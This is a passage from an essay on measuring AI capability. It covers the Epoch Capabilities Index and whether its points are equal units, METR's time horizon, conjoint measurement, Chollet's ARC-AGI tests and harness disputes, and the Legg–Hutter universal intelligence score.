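Most of these analyses start from one score per test, although a single question may require several abilities. An arithmetic word problem requires both reading and arithmetic, so a weakness in either can cause a wrong answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) rates the questions themselves on 18 scales, each for a different demand, such as a particular kind of reasoning or knowledge. A model's results on questions at different levels then show how much of each demand it can handle, which gives a profile of its abilities instead of a single total.

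Profiles sometimes show which of two models is more capable. Suppose model A can handle level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in knowledge, B can handle levels 3 and 4, and C can handle level 2 in both. A and B are each more capable than C, because each is at least as good on both scales and better on at least one. But A is better than B at reasoning and worse at knowledge, so their profiles don't show which of them is more capable. Similarly, GPT-5 nano is better than GPT-4.5 at repairing software but recalls far fewer facts.

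Principal component analysis can rank two models, A and B, by a weighted sum of their benchmark scores, but the weights depend on how scores vary together in the collection of models analyzed. Adding two hundred models that specialize in programming would change the weights and could reverse the order of A and B, even though their own scores stayed the same.

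## The Epoch Capabilities Index: whether its points are equal units

Principal component analysis works best when every model has taken every test, and few models have. Developers stop running old benchmarks once their models get nearly everything right, and the hardest new ones can't separate weak models, which all score about zero. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this problem by putting models from different years on one scale, even if they have no test in common.

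Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the index has the equal steps that Altman's formula requires, and forecasters can use it to measure how fast AI is improving as well as to rank models.

### From test scores to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Their formula is

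score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

On a benchmark with α = 1, a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88 percent is two units above it. Going from 27 to 50 percent therefore takes one unit of capability, and going from 50 to 88 percent takes two.

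The same arithmetic connects models that never took the same test. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and an early model scores 50 percent on it, so its capability is 0. A later model scores 88 percent on the old benchmark, which puts its capability at 2, but only 27 percent on a new one, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 3. If a third model takes only the new benchmark and scores 50 percent, its capability is 3, three units above the first model's.

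Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total.

The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by assigning WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch rescaled and shifted the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model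 at the frontier, with a score of 167.

Percentages of an index score are therefore meaningless. GPT-5's score is 15 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the public index, but on the original scale it was 35 or 46 percent higher, depending on the version of Claude. Changing the scale doesn't affect comparisons of differences, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't, so the claim of equal steps needs a separate argument.

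### What sets the size of a step

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis argues that the steps come from the assumed curve. Some of his evidence comes from Ho and colleagues' own checks, in which they tried both the logistic curve and a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent. On the straight line, steps in capability are proportional to percentage points.

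| Rise in score | Logistic curve with α = 1 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 unit | 23 points |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 units | 38 points |
| 88% to 95% | 0.95 units | 7 points |

The last step is nearly as large as the first with the logistic curve, but less than a third as large with the straight line. The two curves fit the benchmark data about equally well, accounting for 86.4 and 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, so the data give no good reason to prefer either.

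Lewis thinks this choice matters little for the overall picture. If you replace every model's index score with its place in the ranking, the ranks correlate at about 0.97 with the original scores, and the graph over time looks similar. This supports the graph but doesn't show that the index's points are equal units, because places in a ranking aren't equal steps. A laboratory could add ten places between two models by releasing ten slightly different versions.

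His more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, we can't compare a unit at the bottom of the scale, where the tests are old and easy, with a unit at the top. Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics, drops the assumption and requires just that more able test-takers never do worse on average, but it yields only an order.

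Even the shared curve doesn't settle which number is the capability. Define C′ as e^C and D′ as e^D. Then

σ(α(C − D)) = 1/(1 + (D′/C′)^α)

The right-hand side predicts exactly the same score as the left for every model on every benchmark, so both versions will fit Epoch's data equally well, however many scores it collects. Scores depend on the difference between capability and difficulty on the left, and on their ratio on the right. An improvement of one unit on the first scale is therefore always an improvement of 2.7 times on the second.

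The choice affects whether GPT-5 counts as a bigger advance than GPT-4, which people dispute. In a version of the analysis that includes older models, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The jump to GPT-5 is then about 60% larger than the jump to GPT-4, although many people found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less striking, or that the sparse data on older models made the estimates unreliable. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the sizes of the jumps come from the modelling assumptions, so they were unlikely to match people's impressions.

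Epoch concedes part of this, warning in its explanation of the index that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. But this still treats the points as equal steps in something, and the fit alone cannot show what. One commenter on Lewis's essay wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him.

### The time horizon as the same line on another axis

METR's time horizon seems to give a very different picture of progress. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take over a set of mostly software tasks and has models attempt the same ones. For each model it then fits a curve,

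chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task and h is the horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, the odds of success are simply h to t. A model with a horizon of one hour would succeed at two-thirds of half-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks.

This is Epoch's formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR measures difficulty directly, as time, and reports h instead of its logarithm. The index has risen roughly linearly since 2023, while the horizon has risen exponentially.

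Ho and colleagues found that one converts into the other fairly well. Their fitted rule is

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

and the index accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the log of the horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks.

| Model | Capability, C | Horizon from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

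The two steps in capability are nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.56, but in minutes the second step is about eight times as large as the first. Progress therefore looks steady in a plot of the middle column and accelerating in a plot of the right-hand column.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay objected that taking the logarithm of the horizon removes the problem, since the points then fall on straight lines. Lewis replied that a logarithm makes the graph easier to read but doesn't settle whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

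Treating minutes of horizon as equal units of capability has an odd consequence. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719, so this one update would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis acknowledges that the example is slightly unfair, because measurements are uncertain near the top of the range and the update adds only about 40 percent on METR's stricter 80 percent horizon. But any quantity that doubles every six months gains more in seven months than in all the time before.

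Lewis suggests that the exponential comes more from people than from machines. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes some multiple of the time an abler one does. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code, but nobody would conclude that they were ten times as intelligent. On this account, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what we mean by ability than the horizon itself. Lewis admits that time may instead be the better unit, and our impressions only a compressed version of it.

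So saying that a model can do tasks twice as long has a definite meaning, at least for the kinds of tasks METR uses, but it doesn't imply that the model is twice as capable.

Altman's logarithm has the same problem. Like Ruan and colleagues, Ho and colleagues relate capability to the log of training compute within each family of models:

C = k ln F + b

Here F is the compute, and k averages 0.168 over three families of Meta's Llama models. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × 2.30, or about 0.39 units. By the rule for the horizon, however, the horizon grows as F^0.62. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 4.2, so successive increases add more and more minutes. The figures are rough, since k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 among the three families. But whatever the exact value of k, the same compute data produce Altman's equal steps on the index's axis and not on METR's.

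### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues also found that progress at the frontier sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. METR had found that, at around the same time, the doubling time of its horizon fell from about seven months to four.

A sudden change like this is harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one. Relabelling the axis multiplies the slope by some factor, but if the new labels vary smoothly, that factor is the same just before the break as just after it, so the ratio of 1.95 doesn't change. Exponentiating the index can turn steady growth into accelerating growth, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. In noisy data, though, a corner is hard to tell from a bend. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

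Lewis's alternative explanation is that the tests changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the reasoning models of the time were built to do well. He calculates that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones, so their scores respond to smaller differences in capability. If the statistical model doesn't allow for this correctly, or if the newer tests measure a somewhat different ability, steady progress would look like a speed-up.

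METR's horizon might not be an independent check, because its test suite also joins two kinds of task. The shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single software actions, and the rest are mostly longer projects. A project needs many actions to go right, so a small improvement in each action raises the success rate a lot, just as a small improvement in each token does for answers ten tokens long. Progress on METR's tasks sped up at about the point where models moved from single actions to projects.

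The join can also give a more reliable model a lower score. If you change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and drops to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

This is a plausible account of the speed-up, though Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The older benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested on them scored near the top or bottom. WeirdML, which Epoch used as a check, showed no acceleration. That fits his account, but it is only one benchmark. A better check would be to test models from before and after April 2024 on the same large set of questions, chosen to have similar slopes, and see whether progress still speeds up then.

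### Michell's objection and how to test it

Lewis links the problem to Michell's charge that psychologists assume mental attributes are quantities without testing whether they are. Epoch's formula relies on this assumption, because subtracting difficulty from capability makes sense only if both are quantities. The fitting program returns a number for C whether or not they are quantities.

Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement could be used to test whether the index's points are equal units, with model ability and benchmark difficulty as the two factors. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require assuming a curve.

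The first requirement is that models rank in the same order on every test, apart from chance. General benchmarks already fail this requirement, as the mixed results of GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.5 show. Tests that all require similar skills might meet it.

The next requirement is less obvious. Suppose three models take three tests and get these percentages:

| | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
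| Strong model | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Medium model | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Weak model | 10 | 20 | 60 |

The order is consistent, since the stronger model always scores higher and every model scores lowest on the hard test. The medium model scores higher on the hard test (25) than the weak model does on the medium test (20), so the step up in ability more than makes up for the step up in difficulty. Similarly, the strong model scores higher on the medium test (70) than the medium model does on the easy test (65). If ability and difficulty add, the two steps up in ability must together more than make up for the two steps up in difficulty, so the strong model should score higher on the hard test than the weak model does on the easy one. But the strong model scores 50 and the weak model scores 60.

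Relabelling the percentages cannot fix this, because the failure depends only on which scores are higher. If a large table of scores passed every such comparison and met some technical conditions about gaps, that would justify treating units of ability as equal. Ho and colleagues report no such test. Scores generated by their formula would usually fail one, because the formula lets slopes differ between benchmarks. A benchmark with a steep slope can be harder than another for weak models and easier for strong ones, so benchmarks have no consistent order of difficulty.

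Defenders of these statistical models have a reasonable answer to Michell. The psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh argued in 2004 that researchers do test the hypothesis of quantity when they check whether a model fits, though they test it together with the model's other assumptions. Scientists test most hypotheses that way. Epoch's model could have fitted badly, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores it accounts for 81 percent of the variation on average. This is evidence that AI models differ in something general. It is much weaker evidence for equal units, because the straight line fits as well as the logistic curve, and the version with ratios fits exactly as well.

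Others defend a stricter model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, in which every question has the same slope. One more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question, much as 100 more Elo points improve a chess player's odds by the same factor against every opponent. The Rasch model has the additive structure that conjoint measurement tests for. Epoch could perhaps select benchmarks that satisfy it, though the good fit would then be less impressive. Lewis replies that the equal units would be units of log-odds on benchmark questions. Being good at chess more or less consists in winning games, but answering questions about mathematics is only part of being good at mathematics.

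Michell has also raised a puzzle about all such statistical models. They infer the distances between AI models' abilities from borderline questions, which a model gets right only some of the time. If each of ten questions were so precise that every AI model above a certain ability always got it right and every model below always got it wrong, the results would show that a model that passes ten is better than one that passes nine, but not how much better. The test would be more accurate, but it would no longer have equal units.

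Lewis thinks the puzzle may have an answer, because a 70 percent success rate is more informative than a bare pass, but only if the variation comes from the model's ability and not from noise in the test. AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to check this, because they can ask a model the same question a thousand times without tiring it or letting it remember the last attempt.

### What a forecaster can say with an order

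Even if the index only ranks models, it supports many forecasts. A forecaster can predict that the next Claude will outscore GPT-6 Astra, or that a model anyone can download will match Astra's 167 within eighteen months. Both predictions could prove wrong, and neither requires index points to be equal units. The second predicts a delay in months, which are equal units.

The same is true of compute. Researchers can measure how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling by finding later models that match an earlier one and comparing the operations used to train each. Ho and colleagues did this in ten narrow bands of capability and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They don't consider these figures reliable, but the problem is the small number of models, not the scale.

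Some comparisons of gaps are also safe. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, because o3 lies between the other two. But we can't tell from order alone whether the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Lewis believes that people can roughly order some separate gaps by judgment, as when they say that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. That seems right for very unequal gaps, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether progress was faster this year than last.

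A forecaster may even extend a straight line on the index. From a trend of 0.55 units a year, Ho and colleagues project a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, and Epoch publishes curves that turn an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. If someone relabels the axis, the trend line and the curves change together, so the predicted scores stay the same. The forecast assumes that a line that has been straight on this axis will stay straight. That assumption can fail, as it did when a line drawn in September 2024 underestimated the following year's progress. But the forecast doesn't depend on each unit being the same amount of intelligence, so the forecaster shouldn't describe the result as AI improving at a constant rate.

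For questions about size, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another forum essay, recommends tracking particular milestones and comparing sample outputs from two models side by side. Lewis gives similar advice and considers economic measures the least bad summary, because one dollar of revenue is at least worth the same as another. But equal units don't make a trend safe to extrapolate. One commenter on his essay pointed out that, if its recent trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

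## The ARC-AGI tests: intelligence as efficiency of learning

Ordinary benchmarks, the Epoch index and METR's time horizon all measure what a model can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that no level of skill at a known task shows that a machine is intelligent, because its developers can supply the skill. They can write a solution into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did for chess, or keep adding training data.

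OpenAI Five is one of his examples of skill gained from large amounts of training data. It practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try. In principle, even a lookup table could play a video game very well if it stored a good move for enough situations and picked the closest match.

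Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, probably with abilities that would have let her learn many other things.

### Two learners with the same final score

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. For each task, his formula is roughly

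value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen set of tasks. The value is a weight for how much skill at that task matters. The other new terms depend on the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

Priors are the share of that program that the learner's initial knowledge supplies. If the program is 1,000 bits long and the learner starts out needing another 800, its priors are 0.2. Experience is the new, relevant information offered in each round of practice, added up and divided by the program's length. Repeating information the learner has absorbed adds nothing, but information it fails to absorb counts again each time. Generalization difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the program still missing after combining the learner's initial knowledge with the simplest method that worked perfectly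 during practice. It is low for a driver who practises and takes her test on the same dry roads, and higher if the test is on ice.

Suppose two learners take up a new game, and each round of practice offers 8% of the information needed to solve it. The slower learner absorbs only a tenth of that information each round.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of practice | 10 | 100 |
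| Final skill | 90 | 90 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 8 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result (with a value of 1) | 45 | 5.5 |

A benchmark would give both learners a score of 90. The fast learner is about eight times as intelligent at this game according to the formula. The formula would give 0 to a program whose engineers had written in the whole solution, however well it played, because its generalization difficulty would be 0.

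According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), Chollet rejects the assumption that intelligence is a quantity of performance. He still treats it as a quantity, but as a rate of skill gained per unit of practice, like fuel economy. On a single task, two learners with similar priors can be compared mostly by counting how much practice each needed to reach the same level of skill. Averaging over tasks is harder because it requires weights that make skill at chess comparable with skill at cooking. Chollet calls these weights subjective, and changing them could reverse the order of two learners with different strengths.

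The formula does not include compute. All else being equal, a learner that ran a supercomputer for a week between rounds would get the same score as one that ran a laptop for a second. Chollet mentions that a definition could also account for computation, time, energy and risk, but he leaves them out of his own.

Yudkowsky had argued years earlier that the computation an agent uses should count against it. At a 2006 conference on general AI, a researcher suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing cycles per second, its memory and its sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky answered that an agent that needs more of these to accomplish the same task is surely less intelligent. Achille and Soatto's later proposal to judge systems by success per unit of compute is close to this view. A defender of scaling can reply that the researcher wasn't comparing agents on the same task, and that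 more processing is meant for harder tasks. That is a good argument that processing power causes ability, but it doesn't show that processing power is a measure of ability.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning is all that people ordinarily mean by intelligence. A retired physicist may learn more slowly than her students and still solve problems that none of them can, and most people would call her intelligent. Chollet wanted a definition that would be useful for designing tests, and he doesn't claim that his is the one true definition.

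### Coloured grids and games without instructions

No program can calculate the length of the shortest solution to every task, so Chollet designed a test to control for priors and experience. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. For each puzzle, the solver sees about three examples of an input grid and the correct output, then has to draw the output for a new input. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The puzzles require no language or facts, only notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, which Chollet takes to be innate. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing earlier ones shouldn't help much.

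The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules take more steps to work out. In one puzzle, a key shows coloured shapes with different numbers of holes, and the solver has to give each remaining shape the colour that matches its number of holes. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

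The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3, the third version, in that paper. It consists of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. One game, called tu93, is something like a maze, with guards and moving patrols.

On the first two versions, a solver gets credit for a puzzle only if every cell is right. On the third, the score for each completed level is

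(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 100 actions where a typical successful human player takes 10 gets 1 percent for that level. Actions are a rough count of experience, so this is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of right answers.

### Scores since 2020

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | 2020 | about 20% |
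| | Competition winner | 2024 | 53.5% |
| | OpenAI's o3 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| | Competition winner | 2025 | 24% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

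The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers.

These percentages don't measure a single quantity. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the first version, 90.4 on the second and 30.2 on the third. Even within the third version, ratios of scores are hard to interpret. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls GPT-5.6 Sol 20 times better than its predecessor, which scored 0.43 percent. But the formula squares efficiency, so halving the number of actions quadruples the score. A model that completes every level with twice the human number of actions gets 25 percent, and one that matches people gets 100.

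The scoring rule has also changed. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25 percent for Opus 4.6 and described a human baseline set by the second-best of ten players. The foundation's paper of the following month uses a less strict baseline, a typical successful player, and reports 0.50 percent.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 percent

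With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9 percent with this harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting at "none". On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter. The news site EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two scores in late October.

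OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 percent when OpenAI used its own software with similar memory features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software built specifically for the test is not.

That line is reasonable because a harness can supply a strategy that doesn't transfer, as one built for Opus 4.6 did. Researchers at Duke University built it after seeing some of the games, and it raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The adapter contains no strategy for the games. It also seems to put the model in conditions closer to those of the human players, who kept their memories between moves, though they had no notepad.

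The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, so its score is better for comparing models, while the adapter's score shows more of what Astra can do. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's standard-harness score of 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain.

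### Fewer actions at a higher price

With the adapter at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that models either failed to work out a game or played it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually won. If that pattern holds, differences between scores mostly reflect how many levels a model can work out, and gradual differences in learning speed matter less than the formula suggests.

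People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. Most of a player's fee paid for time and willingness to take part. At electricity prices, the energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

So Astra learned from fewer actions than people did but used far more money and energy. Whether it is the more efficient learner depends on which resource you count. The foundation chose to use actions as a proxy for all the others, and acknowledges in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that this was an "opinionated decision". A model's calculations between moves don't count as actions, however long they take.

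Cost per task at least shows some of that hidden effort. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy on the tests differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But higher spending doesn't reliably go with higher scores. Thinking longer before each move apparently saved money over the whole game for Astra. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7 percent for $26,098 at maximum reasoning and 35.2 percent for $49,791 with reasoning off.

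### More scale, new methods or more practice

In 2019, Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to make real progress on ARC. He expected a solution to come from programs that write other programs from hand-built components. By 2026, neural networks had nearly perfect scores on the first version, which looks like a success for the scaling hypothesis on a test designed to resist scaling.

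The history is less favourable to scaling than that. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low. Even in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the latest models did poorly on that test without a reasoning stage. Scores rose after researchers changed the method, first by training a model further on each puzzle's examples during the test, and then by training models to reason before answering. The winning system in the 2025 competition had only 4 billion parameters and ran under a strict compute limit, yet it scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 3 percent for o3 on a different set of hidden puzzles.

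These new methods also use a lot of compute, and they are general learning methods of the kind Sutton recommended. The results fit Gwern's weak scaling hypothesis, under which researchers have to find the right algorithms piece by piece and can then scale each one. They count against his strong version, at least if "simply training larger networks" means more of the pre-training that produced GPT-3. The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to judge, because OpenAI has not published how much compute Astra took or how its training differed from GPT-5.6 Sol's. But training compute can't explain the gap between Astra's two scores, because the model was the same.

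Developers may also have given models the skill by training them on many similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned they could. A model can invent new grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. ARC Prize believes that leading models had this kind of intensive practice on the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not how much that contributed to its score.

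There is similar evidence for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The creator of Witness thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

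If models did practise on lookalikes, Chollet's formula would give them lower scores, because practice before the test raises priors and lowers generalization difficulty. The published scores can't include that correction, because ARC Prize can count a model's actions during a game but doesn't know what the model saw in training. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the efficiency that Chollet proposed as the measure of intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) instead tests whether a model that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related ones.

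### Replacing a test after models pass it

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI could learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and the games are a small sample of such skills. Unlike most of life, they have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize also says it made clear at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra's results elsewhere partly support this caution. According to TNW, Astra scored no higher at its release than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's composite index, which the firm replaced with a harder version the next day.

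Chollet argued in 2019 that a chess program displays the intelligence of the people who made it, so success at a known task was never good evidence of the program's own intelligence. He was answering the common charge that critics of AI keep changing their standards. The historian Pamela McCorduck, for example, complained that whenever a computer learned to do something impressive, critics would say that it wasn't thinking.

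It is fair to replace a test that models may have practised for, just as schools write new exam papers each year. In 2019 Chollet had already listed ARC's weaknesses, including possible shortcuts and all-or-nothing marking, and suggested letting the solver interact with a task and counting the feedback it needed. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, follows that suggestion fairly closely.

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A low AI score on a new test therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks, and can't by itself show how far machines are from general intelligence. It does show that such tasks still exist. If designers searched hard and could no longer find any, that would be strong evidence that the gap between people and AI had closed, so AI can meet the standard even though the tests keep changing.

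ARC-AGI would no longer be a fixed standard if the ARC Prize Foundation stopped requiring that ordinary people be able to pass its tests. The foundation says it is exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI, and for open-ended innovation. These may be useful to measure, but most people can't design a better AI system, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

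## The Legg–Hutter score: a definition that makes intelligence one number

Chollet's formula averages over a chosen set of tasks, and choosing different tasks could reverse the ranking of two learners. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid this choice by including every task that a computer could set. If their definition works, intelligence is a single number that applies equally to people, flies and chess programs.

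Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions by psychologists and others. Most describe an individual who succeeds at some goal in surroundings not fully known in advance. They summarized the definitions by saying that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

### Reward in every computable environment

In this framework, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, and it responds to each action with an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is how the coins land, and a right guess earns a reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess 1. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its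 guess.

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the reference machine. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

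There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one of 10 bits about 1/1,000. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone taking an intelligence test might have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but the expected answer is 10, which comes from the simpler rule of adding 2 each time. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents that prefer the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

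Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but it gets a very low score because chess has a small weight and the program is useless at everything else. A crude learner that only remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, favours simple ones that fit its experience so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how high people would score. Much of the human brain is specialized for human senses, so they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

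### Equal steps in expected reward

The score has equal steps, which are hard to find in other measures. A rise of 0.01 is the same amount of weighted reward anywhere on the scale. But choosing weights and adding up the results gives equal steps of this kind for any list of marks. One more point on a pupil's average mark is the same amount anywhere on the scale, but that doesn't show that academic ability is a quantity.

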